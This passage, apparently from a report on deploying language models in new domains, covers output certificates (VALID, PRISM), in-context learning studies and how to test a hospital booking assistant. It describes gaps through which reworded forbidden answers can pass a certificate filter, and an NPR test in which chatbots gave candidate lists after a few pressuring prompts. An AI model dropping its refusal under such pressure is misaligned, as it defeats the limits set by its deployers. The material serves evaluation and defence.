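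Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with an in-domain and an out-of-domain answer. The main model gives every token in both answers a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the in-domain answer and 0.01 in the out-of-domain answer. With k = 2, N = 10 and T = 1, the factor 2^(kN) is 2²⁰, or about a million.

| | In-domain answer | Out-of-domain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability, L(y\|x) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
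| Guide's probability, G(y) | about 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Limit, 2²⁰ × G(y) | about 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Result | Passes | Rejected |

With k = 2, the main model's probability per token can be, on average, up to four times the guide's. In the example, it is twice the guide's for the first answer and ten times for the second.

An attacker's usual approach, finding a prompt that makes the forbidden answer as likely as possible, guarantees rejection here because a probability near 1 is far above the limit of 10⁻¹⁴. The answer can get through only if the prompt makes the model very unlikely to write it. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the answer "The cow drinks milk" is more likely to fail the test after the prompt "Repeat after me: The cow drinks milk", which makes it very probable, than after a vague question about which animal drinks milk.

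### What the certificate does not cover

The limit applies to one exact string of tokens, but an attacker who wants advice on tax fraud would accept any of the countless ways to word it. If there are 10²⁰ versions and each has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁴, the limits add up to a million. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, this total doesn't limit the chance that the model gives the advice in some form.

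Summing the inequality over all forbidden answers of N tokens gives a total of at most T × 2^(kN) × G(F), where G(F) is the guide's combined probability for those answers. With k = 2 and T = 1, this bound is informative only if G(F) is below about 10⁻⁶ for ten-token answers, or about 10⁻⁶⁰ for 100-token answers. Nobody can check this by listing all the forbidden answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for harmful outputs. There are generally too many possible texts to compute the total probability of harmful ones exactly, so the paper looks for upper and lower bounds on it.

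Emde and colleagues define a *domain certificate* as the largest individual limit across a set of forbidden answers. In practice, they calculate it for a finite list, and forbidden answers that are not on the list may have higher limits.

Taking the largest limit instead of the sum can also mislead a deployer. Emde and colleagues consider a system that handles ten requests per second and whose deployer can tolerate one out-of-domain answer from the list per year. They suggest a certificate of about 10⁻⁹, which is roughly right for a list with one answer, since the system handles about 315 million requests a year. But if the list has 1,000 answers, each with a limit of 10⁻⁹, the certificate would allow up to 315 such answers a year. The deployer could avoid this error by adding up the limits for all the answers on the list.

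The certificate also doesn't show that an answer is correct or suits the question. The guide computes the answer's probability without using the prompt, so a good answer to one question can pass the test as a bad answer to another. "Once a year" may be right for a question about filing tax reports, but it could also pass as advice on how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answers, so that "shower" would appear and lower the guide's probability. They also expect the guide to distinguish poorly between similar sentences with opposite meanings.

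A different kind of certificate could give the hospital an upper limit on how often a separate checker is wrong. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives such a limit for the average error of a language model that judges other models' outputs. The limit holds with a chosen level of confidence, but only if the requests and answers in use come from the same distribution as the sample used for certification. A new attack could break that condition. VALID's limit would still hold under the attack, but it covers only one answer at a time.

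### Tests of VALID and what it costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical question answering. The medical test used Llama 3 8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million weights. They trained the guide on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a collection based on medical research, and then on the main model's answers. The forbidden list consisted of answers to non-medical questions.

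With k set so that VALID rejected 10% of legitimate answers, 95% of the out-of-domain answers in each of the three domains had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. A limit this low is less impressive than it sounds, because any long text has a low probability. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻¹².

A better measure compares the limit with the main model's probability of giving the same answer under an ordinary prompt. In the medical test, the limit was lower by a median factor of about 10²⁴. Even this understates the protection against an attack, because a hostile prompt could make the main model much more likely to give that answer.

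VALID rejects more legitimate answers as the certificate gets tighter. With one try per request, a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of them. On a PubMedQA test in which the model answers yes, no or maybe, the score fell from 73.4% without VALID to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. An item counted as correct only if the model chose the right option and a longer reference answer passed VALID's test.

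On medical and related questions from MMLU, the score was only 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing because any model satisfies it. With a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰, the score was 14.1%. Emde and colleagues describe this evidence as mixed. PubMedQA was also the source of the guide's training data, so the MMLU result may better indicate what happens when legitimate questions differ from the guide's examples.

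Allowing five tries roughly halved the share of legitimate requests rejected at most of the thresholds, while raising the limit only fivefold. If every legitimate request had the same 15% chance of rejection on each independent try, five tries would reduce rejections to less than 0.01%. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that VALID rejects nearly every draft for some requests. More tries also help little when a model is set to give almost the same answer each time.

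Training the medical guide took only about two hours on eight H100 chips, and running it adds little computation because it is far smaller than the main model. Access may be a greater difficulty, because the software needs the main model's probability for every token of the answer, which some providers of closed models do not supply. The software also has to withhold the whole answer until the test is complete.

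The guide, which covers only the permitted domain, can be too weak to replace the general model but still good enough to recognise whether an answer belongs to that domain. On an artificial number-sorting task, Emde and colleagues found that a small specialist produced valid results 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for a more general model.

### Starting from a pretrained guide

Zhang, Qian and colleagues argue in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (2026) that a guide trained from scratch has too little language understanding. Their method, PRISM, starts with the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B and trains it on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 non-medical ones, whereas VALID's guide is trained only on medical answers.

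Two of the four training methods tested worked well. PRISM-GA raises the guide's probability for medical answers and lowers it for non-medical ones. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score, high for medical and low for non-medical. The other two methods use a reference model to keep the guide from changing too much, which seems to have prevented it from separating the two kinds of answer sharply.

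PRISM improved detection only moderately, because VALID was already good at it. On real chatbot conversations from a source absent from the training data, the AUC rose from 0.970 for VALID to 0.996 for PRISM-GA and 0.999 for PRISM-BC. The improvement was much larger on disguised requests. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 100 mathematics problems disguised as medical stories. VALID's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.48, compared with 0.97 for PRISM-GA and a perfect 1 for PRISM-BC.

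False medical claims were harder to detect. The researchers reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had a model write convincing explanations for the false answers. PRISM-BC reached an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.801 for VALID and 0.841 for the pretrained guide without extra training. PRISM can detect some wrong answers in the right domain, but it misses many.

The largest differences appeared when the researchers repeated the PubMedQA test with certificates. Without any restriction, the model scored 72.5%.

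| Guide | Score at 10⁻⁵ | Score at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

VALID's scores here are far below the 66.7% and 47.7% that Emde and colleagues reported, although Zhang and colleagues used the guide that the original team had released. The most likely reason is that the new study's forbidden list also drew on general chatbot conversations. A domain certificate depends on the worst answer in the list, so if the guide gives even one listed answer a fairly high probability, the deployer must lower k for every request. PRISM-GA's results are close to VALID's original ones but come from a different list. Certificates with the same number are therefore comparable only if they use the same list.

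### A classifier score in place of a probability

PRISM-BC made its certificate 100,000 times stricter with no downside, which seems almost too good. Its guide no longer computes a probability, so it is unclear whether the limit still means anything.

VALID's limit on each answer still holds if a classifier's raw score replaces log G(y). The proof uses only two facts about G(y), that it is never negative and that it doesn't depend on the prompt. The raw score can't replace G(y) itself because it can be negative.

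With a classifier as the guide, the values for all possible answers no longer have to add up to at most 1. That constraint prevents a guide that computes probabilities from giving a high value to very many answers at once, so most long texts unlike its training data automatically get a tiny value. A classifier can give a high score to any number of answers, including forbidden ones that nobody thought to put on the list, and for those the limit may exceed 1. The formula for the total over all forbidden answers also loses its meaning, because G(F) is no longer a probability.

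The size of the limit also becomes partly arbitrary. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 100 keeps their order but makes the limits for low-scoring answers much smaller. In the extreme case, a filter could assign 0 to every answer on the forbidden list and 1 to everything else. It would have a perfect certificate of 0 for the list and reject no legitimate answers, but it would let through every forbidden answer worded differently from those on the list.

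A guide that computes probabilities could also produce a misleading certificate by assigning 0 to just the listed answers. VALID's guide avoids this problem because it is trained only on permitted text, so its low probabilities for the listed answers are some evidence of the probabilities it assigns to other unfamiliar text. Both versions of PRISM train on forbidden examples, so their certificates are weaker evidence if the listed answers come from the same sources as those examples.

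The best evidence for PRISM-BC is therefore that it separated medical from non-medical answers almost perfectly in conversations from new sources. This supports using it to filter answers. A hospital that did so would still have to measure the filter's error rate on real bookings, as with any classifier, and could not treat a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ as the probability of an off-topic answer.

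## Extending a model to a new domain through its prompt

The hospital also needs its assistant to write bookings in a private query language, which no developer trained it to do. A hospital that rents its model may be unable to retrain it, so its main option is to add useful material to the prompt. There are several kinds of material, which differ in how much of the new domain they contain.

| Material | Example at the hospital | What it gives the model |
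|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are an expert in hospital booking systems." | No facts about the query language |
| Instructions | "Check that the slot is free before you book it." | A procedure, but not the commands for it |
| Solved examples | Ten patients' requests, each with the correct query | Some commands in use, from which the model must infer the rest |
| Reference documents | The manual for the query language | All the rules, which the model must find and apply |
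| Working code or tools | A function that takes a patient, a clinic and a time and writes the query | The query itself, once the model fills in the details |

Researchers call the use of a few solved examples few-shot prompting.

### Two accounts of in-context learning

Material in the prompt can improve a model's answers without changing its weights, and researchers disagree about how this happens. On the *selection account*, the model learned many skills in training, and the prompt steers it towards the right one. On the *learning account*, the model learns from the prompt how to do something it could not do before.

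The selection account has a simple mathematical form. Let x be the request, y the answer, c the added material and s a skill from training. Then

p(y | x, c) = Σₛ p(s | x, c) × p(y | x, s).

The material c changes only the weight on each skill. If a model puts 20% of the weight on a skill that succeeds 90% of the time and 80% on one that succeeds 10% of the time, its accuracy is 26%. Examples that raise the weight on the better skill to 95% increase accuracy to 86%. No prompt can raise it above 90%, and if every skill fails on the hospital's query language, no prompt helps. On the learning account, c also belongs in the last factor because what the model has read changes how well it can do the task, so the 90% limit no longer applies.

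The selection account therefore predicts small gains from prompting in an unfamiliar domain and larger gains in domains close to the training data. It also predicts that a short cue should work nearly as well as a full manual when the model already has the skill. The learning account predicts that informative material should help more than cues, especially in domains where the model has the least knowledge.

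Sharma and Chopra favour selection, concluding from EsoLang-Bench that in-context learning mainly activates what a model absorbed in training. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, take a position in between. They argue that the knowledge in a prompt can be new, but the model must already have the reasoning ability to use it. Their view points to a weakness in the debate, since "skill" can mean something very general. A model that has never seen the hospital's query language may have learned from thousands of other manuals how to follow a manual. If that counts as a skill, the selection account can explain almost any success.

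### Solved examples in unfamiliar programming languages

The basic EsoLang-Bench prompt contained the language's full documentation. A second version added three solved programs that demonstrated loops, input and output, and arithmetic. Sharma and Chopra report that the examples raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.505). Their scores by language give a smaller gain. Across five languages, the five models solved 26 of 2,000 problems without the examples and 31 with them, an increase of 0.25 points. GPT-5.4's improvement in Befunge-98, from 2 problems to 7, equals the net gain across all models and languages.

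Including the language's rules in the prompt also helped less than one might hope. Between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's programs in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare failed before they could run. Its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, and its Shakespeare programs included lines for characters who had not been introduced. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs were valid code, and logic errors were the most common fault.

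If a model has a skill and fails only because the prompt doesn't reliably select it, repeated attempts should sometimes succeed. Sharma and Chopra let each model try every problem eight times, and no model solved any of the Whitespace problems. Yet GPT-5.4 solved all 80 when it worked as an agent with tools. It could write working Whitespace programs, but neither documentation nor repeated attempts got it to do so in a single reply.

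*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) found a much larger benefit from examples. The researchers had models write solutions, checked them by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts. Solutions by DeepSeek raised accuracy in the language Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, and the same technique raised accuracy in Minipy from 51% to 65%.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to the languages. They argue that those in the earlier study derive from Python, so examples let a model reuse its knowledge of Python, whereas Brainfuck has no such connection to a language the model knows. That would fit the selection account well, but Pyth resembles Python less than this suggests, since most of its commands are single characters and operators come before their arguments. The examples also differed, because those for Pyth were solutions to similar problems from the same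 test, while those for EsoLang-Bench covered only the basics. The gain on Pyth could therefore be due as much to the similarity of the problems as to the similarity of the languages. A hospital can act on either explanation by choosing examples close to the requests it expects.

### Translating from a grammar book

Kalamang is a newly documented language with almost no text for a model to train on. In 2024 Tanzer and colleagues put a grammar of about 500 pages into the prompt and reported that language models could then translate between Kalamang and English. This looked like strong evidence for the learning account, because the models had hardly any knowledge of Kalamang from training for the prompt to select.

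In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked which part of the book helped the model translate. They separated the book's translated Kalamang words and sentences from its explanations of the grammar, then tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, on 100 test examples. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in words and short sequences of letters.

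| Added to the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five examples for each word to be translated | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book, but removing them didn't lower scores for translation into English, and lowered scores for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points. When the researchers laid the examples out more clearly, with a word-by-word gloss, that drop shrank to 0.7 points. Scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations gave no significant benefit beyond adding more of those words. The added words are probably also why the explanations alone doubled the score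 into Kalamang.

The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, two languages that models have seen a little of. For Guarani, the whole book lowered Gemini's score from 26.6 to 22.2. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found much the same for Manchu. Grammar passages selected for their relevance to each sentence still helped little compared with a dictionary and translated examples.

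Grammar was more useful in tasks about grammar. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words out of order. When they added a short list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order, to the examples, accuracy improved by up to 3 points.

The gains from examples are hard to explain by selection alone, because the model had to get the Kalamang words from the prompt. They are better evidence that it learned vocabulary than that it learned rules. This suggests that, for the hospital, a set of correct queries covering every command may help more than the manual's prose. But a query language is far more regular than Kalamang, so a newer model may make better use of its rules.

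### New rules in long documents

Dou and colleagues directly tested how well models use new rules. Specialists wrote or adapted 500 long documents for CL-bench, including the laws of a fictional country, manuals for invented products and altered scientific definitions. They set 1,899 tasks that require this material. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

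These scores rule out the strictest version of the selection account, since the models could solve almost nothing from memory. The scores also understate the models' performance, because a task has 16.6 grading criteria on average and an answer must meet all of them to pass. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about a quarter of such tasks.

One of the documents describes the software of a fictional drone delivery firm, and the task based on it resembles what the hospital needs. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro identified the command as undocumented and refused to use it, but the alternative it wrote left out the required airspace request, the drone's number and the destination. Its response met two of the four criteria. A hospital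 assistant could fail in the same way by rejecting an invalid command but then writing a booking without the patient's name.

Such failures were typical. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the document, 62% misapplied something in it, and some did both. The information needed was seldom missing. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the document, and most of these were stated explicitly. It also tested twelve methods intended to help models use their context, but they gave only limited gains over pasting in the whole document.

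Models did best when they could look up an explicit provision. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of tasks about regulations. Across all ten models, the average was 11.8% on tasks that involved working out a law from data or reasoning inside a simulated environment. Examples seem to help most when they contain pieces of the answer, which could reconcile these results with the Kalamang ones, in which examples beat rules. A translated sentence contains words that the model can copy, while a table of measurements requires it to discover the rule.

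Scores had risen only a little by autumn 2026. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports 27.0% for Kimi-K3 and 27.6% for Hy4-preview. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) gives 28.1% as the best published result, which GPT-5.1 achieved with a method that lists requirements from the document, checks the answer against them and corrects it. None of these figures comes from the strongest closed models of that autumn, such as GPT-6 Astra.

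Training can make a model better at using documents in general. The AllSpark Team changed the names and numbers in public documents so that a model relying on memory would answer incorrectly. It kept only questions that a stronger model answered well with the document and poorly without it. Training on about 10,000 of these questions raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on CL-bench from 13.7% to 24.6%, slightly above that of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. The smaller model's recall of facts did not improve.

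That result best fits the position of Dou and colleagues. Using an unfamiliar document appears to be a general skill learned in training, and the document then supplies content that training did not. For the hospital, a model's knowledge of databases may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it will follow the manual.

### Written advice and working code

In the June 2026 study of coding agents, the strongest agents succeeded in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 by writing programs that generated the code. Sharma and colleagues tried to pass this strategy to three weaker agents. In one condition, they added advice to the system prompt to use a generator, build reusable parts, test locally, and regenerate faulty parts instead of patching them. In another, they also supplied a small library of helper code, taken mainly from Claude Opus 4.6's work. The library could assign memory cells, do arithmetic,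 and print numbers, but contained no solutions to the test problems.

The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80. Opus 4.6 solved 64 in each language without help.

| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and library | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
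| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |

The advice made almost no difference, although under the selection account it should have helped, since it names a technique and all three agents can write Python. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini was building the parts that make the technique work, rather than coming up with the idea.

The library's success is not clear evidence for the learning account either, because an agent can call a ready-made function to print a number without knowing how Brainfuck prints numbers. The library moved much of the task from Brainfuck to Python, which the agents already knew. Even with the library, Haiku 4.5 could not combine the parts, so a tool that helps one model may not help another.

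This is encouraging for the hospital, because its engineers know the query language. They can write a function that takes a patient, a clinic and a time and produces the query, so the assistant only has to work out those three things from the conversation. This would prevent syntax errors, though the assistant could still choose the wrong clinic.

### Packaged skills for agents

Many deployers now use agent skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference files. The agent's software shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model chooses which ones to open. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and software on 87 tasks, with and without suitable skills. The skills could contain expertise for a class of problems but not the answer to the task. Adding them raised the average pass rate from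 33.9% to 50.5%.

All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. But the average gain is probably higher than a deployer should expect, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

The pattern across domains favours the learning account. Skills raised scores by 28.8 points on natural science tasks, 11.6 on software engineering, and 9.7 on mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that are scarce in training data. Room for improvement doesn't explain the gap between science and software engineering, because agents without skills already scored higher on the science tasks (42.0% against 37.6%). But Li and colleagues inferred how familiar each domain was rather than measuring it.

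In the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested, agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some put so much effort into writing them that they had too little left for the task, and some followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. Model-written examples did help in the Pyth experiment, but people had checked each one first.

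Short skills worked better than exhaustive ones. Compact and standard-length skills gave gains of 19.0 and 21.5 points, while comprehensive documentation gave 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 to 19 for tasks with fewer. The tasks with many skills may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that trimming a given skill would help.

Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The worst drop was 7.4 points, or about 4 of the 54 runs in each condition, so chance could account for some of these drops. But Li and colleagues found recurring causes in the agents' records, such as a skill that prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better method the agent would otherwise have used. A skill should therefore state when it does not apply.

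Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) object in *SkillBuffBench* that hand-picked skills give an upper bound on the benefit, since a deployed agent often has to find the right skill in a large library of mostly irrelevant ones. This objection matters less for the hospital's assistant, which has one job and could have just one or two skills installed.

### Expert roles

A role is the easiest thing to add to a prompt and contains the least information. EsoLang-Bench assigned every model the role of expert programmer, but all of them still scored zero in Whitespace. Every prompt included the role, so the benchmark can't show whether it helped a little.

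In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of open models. They found that adding a role to the prompt did not improve accuracy. A particular role did help on some questions, but they could not reliably predict which role would help. The models are now old, and the questions had short factual answers, so the study provides little evidence about how roles affect tone or which topics a model will discuss.

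The selection account would predict this result for a model that already tries to answer correctly. "You are a cardiologist" can steer a model towards medical vocabulary, but a question about the heart does that too. The hospital should still state the assistant's role to help define the scope, but should not expect the word "expert" to teach the model a query language.

### Prompts tuned on other data

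Deployers often refine a prompt by trying variants on a set of test requests and keeping the best, and some automate this. The chosen prompt may fit that set too closely. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that prompts tuned on one group of data, such as one kind of customer review, could lose much of their advantage on another. Adding unlabelled examples from the new group to the tuning data improved results on that group. The study used models from 2023, and stronger models may be less sensitive to wording.

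A prompt that works in one language can also fail in another, as one of the reminder prompts did with Mistral 24B. The benefit of a prompt can also vary with the software that runs the model. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from skills in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, with the same tasks and skills.

The AllSpark Team's experiments provide a parallel from training. In one version, a final round of reinforcement learning raised the model's CL-bench score from 19.8% to 24.5% but lowered its score on a companion test about everyday life from 10.4% to 9.1%. With a different teacher model, both scores rose. Improvement on the tuning data is thus weak evidence of improvement on other data, even when the two tests are meant to measure the same ability.

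If the hospital tunes its prompt on messages from adult patients, it should set aside some messages from parents and carers and test the final prompt on them. It should repeat the test when it changes the model or the software around it.

### Whether a narrower scope makes answers more accurate

Telling a model to answer fewer kinds of question does not, by itself, seem to make its remaining answers more accurate, though its overall accuracy can rise. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 messages, 900 of them about bookings. It answers 90% of the booking messages correctly and half of the other 100, so its overall accuracy is 86%. If it starts to decline the other 100, the accuracy of its answers rises to 90%, but it still handles the same 810 booking messages correctly.

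The comparison of restriction methods by Yunis and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Circuit breakers made Mistral 7B refuse more often but did not improve its performance on the permitted tasks. Fine-tuning did improve that performance, but the gain came from training on correct answers, not from the refusals.

OffTopicEval did not check whether in-scope answers were correct, so it cannot show whether restriction prompts affect their accuracy. A hospital could test this easily by sending its assistant the same booking requests with and without the list of forbidden topics and comparing the answers.

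A narrow scope can still help indirectly, by making it practical to write better examples and functions for the prompt. An assistant that only handles appointments needs a few dozen worked queries and a handful of functions, which engineers can write and check by hand. An assistant for the whole hospital would need far more, and the results for Guarani and for exhaustive skills suggest that lengthening a prompt can make it worse. The benefit would come from the added examples and functions, so the hospital could miss it by narrowing the scope without adding them.

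## Verification before deployment in a new domain

Before the appointment assistant starts on real bookings, the hospital needs evidence for four separate claims:

1. It handles in-scope requests well enough. The hospital might accept one wrong booking in 1,000, for example.
2. It declines out-of-scope requests, including those that a patient disguises as part of a booking.
3. When it is likely to be wrong, the request reaches a clerk who can deal with it.
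4. All this holds for the hospital's real patients, and not only for the engineers who wrote the test messages.

An assistant can pass the tests for one claim and fail those for the others. For instance, it might recognise every doubtful booking but forward it to an inbox that nobody reads until Monday. Each claim therefore needs its own test cases and pass mark. The hospital should set the pass marks before testing, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever score the assistant got.

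### Operating conditions

No test can show that a self-driving car is safe on every road in all weather, so its developers state the conditions in which it is supposed to drive. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls these conditions the *operational design domain* in its standard J3016. They can include the type of road, the area, the weather and the time of day. A driverless car that is outside these conditions has to reach a safe state, for example by pulling over.

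The hospital can write a similar statement for its assistant. Operating conditions include the assistant's scope, meaning which requests it should answer, as well as who is asking, what language they use and what software is running.

| | The assistant handles the request if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | An adult is booking for themselves or for one child | A clerk takes over |
| Language | The message is in English or Spanish | The patient gets the number of the interpreting service |
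| Clinic | The prompt contains the clinic's current booking rules | A clerk takes over |
| Urgency | The patient mentions no possible emergency | The assistant first tells the patient to call the emergency number |
| Software | The booking database is responding | The patient gets the front desk's number |

For each row, the testers collect ordinary cases inside the condition, cases near its edge, and cases outside it that should trigger the fallback. The last column also requires a way to detect when a condition fails. Software can easily detect that the database is down, but somebody at the clinic has to be responsible for reporting rule changes because software can't detect them.

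### What a benchmark score leaves open

Developers often report high scores on medical exams, but these scores can depend on the form of the questions, so a test at the hospital is still needed. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then kept the 68 questions for which this new option was correct. All six models did worse on the altered questions, with drops ranging from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

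The models may have relied partly on recognising a familiar answer. But the altered questions are harder, because a model has to reject every other option instead of choosing the most plausible one. Without doctors' scores on both versions, it is hard to tell how much of the fall reflects poor reasoning. The models are old, and the two that had been trained to reason before answering lost the least. Whichever explanation is right, a small change of format was enough to make the original score a bad guide for deployers.

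Exams also don't test how well a model works when a patient is using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. When given the situations directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in about 56%. People using the same models did no better than the control group. They named a relevant condition in at most about a third of cases and chose the right level of care in at most about 44%.

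Users left out symptoms, and models gave them a mix of good and bad suggestions. Two people described a suspected brain haemorrhage in similar words and got opposite advice. Bean and colleagues also used language models to play the patients, but these simulated conversations did not predict how real people fared. A hospital that tests its assistant only on simulated patients may therefore not learn how well it works for real ones. Booking an appointment is much simpler than deciding whether a headache is dangerous, so the gap between simulated and real patients may be smaller for a booking assistant, but the hospital can only find out by watching some real patients use it.

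### Testing what patients will actually use

A chatbot's answers depend on its system prompt, tools and filters as well as its model. A dispute before the US midterm elections shows how this can undermine a test. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, covers a study of seven chatbots by the Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of all answers, the mistakes were serious enough that a person relying on them might vote on the wrong day or register too late. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

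Anthropic objected that the researchers had done some of their work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar. That comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Running every question through the website would have avoided the dispute.

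There are good reasons to expect a public chatbot to answer differently from its underlying model when that model is tested through a developer interface. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that voting rules vary between states, often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. A model that answers from memory may therefore give a deadline from a previous election. In Anthropic's tests, two of its models searched the web on 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, which a model connected without a search tool could not do. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a feed of voting information from Democracy Works that is built into ChatGPT, so a test of the underlying model alone would miss it. Experts who tested five models through developer interfaces before the 2024 election acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these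 don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

The hospital should therefore send its test messages through its own website, with the final prompt, tools, filters and model settings in place. It should also test whole conversations, because a chatbot that refuses a request at first may comply later. NPR posed as three different voters and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, which often mentioned that the voter was in a hurry, four of them gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter.

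OpenAI responded that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) supports this, reporting that about 0.01% of US conversations in the week analysed asked whom or what to vote for. But the objection only concerns how often the failure occurs, and NPR had tested whether the refusal holds. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 conversations has about a 74% chance of containing no such request. The hospital therefore needs random samples of its traffic to measure common errors, and deliberate tests to measure how the assistant handles rare requests.

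### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the assistant handles every one of n test bookings correctly. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100 clean cases, the limit is about 3%. To bring it down to 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 clean cases.

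A test with a few failures can still support the same limit, but it has to be larger.

| Failures found | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

The hospital has to choose the number of cases in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if the engineers keep adding cases until the limit looks acceptable. A larger test that allows some failures also makes the hospital less likely to reject a good assistant. If the hospital required no failures in 3,000 cases, an assistant that fails only once in 10,000 bookings would still have a 26% chance of missing the target.

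At 200 bookings a day, 3,000 cases take 15 days to collect. During that time the assistant can write each booking without sending it, while a clerk makes the real booking and compares the two. These cases support only the first of the four claims. A limit on how often the assistant answers off-topic requests has to be estimated from off-topic requests, and a limit on missed handovers from cases that should have gone to a clerk. A certificate for individual answers, such as VALID's, doesn't replace these counts, because it doesn't limit how often a booking is wrong.

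### Cases that count for less

The formula assumes independent cases, but testers often make many cases from a few. If engineers write 300 requests and have a language model reword each one ten ways, they get 3,000 messages. But if all ten versions of a request succeed or fail together, the test contains only 300 independent cases, and a result with no failures gives a limit of 1%, not 0.1%.

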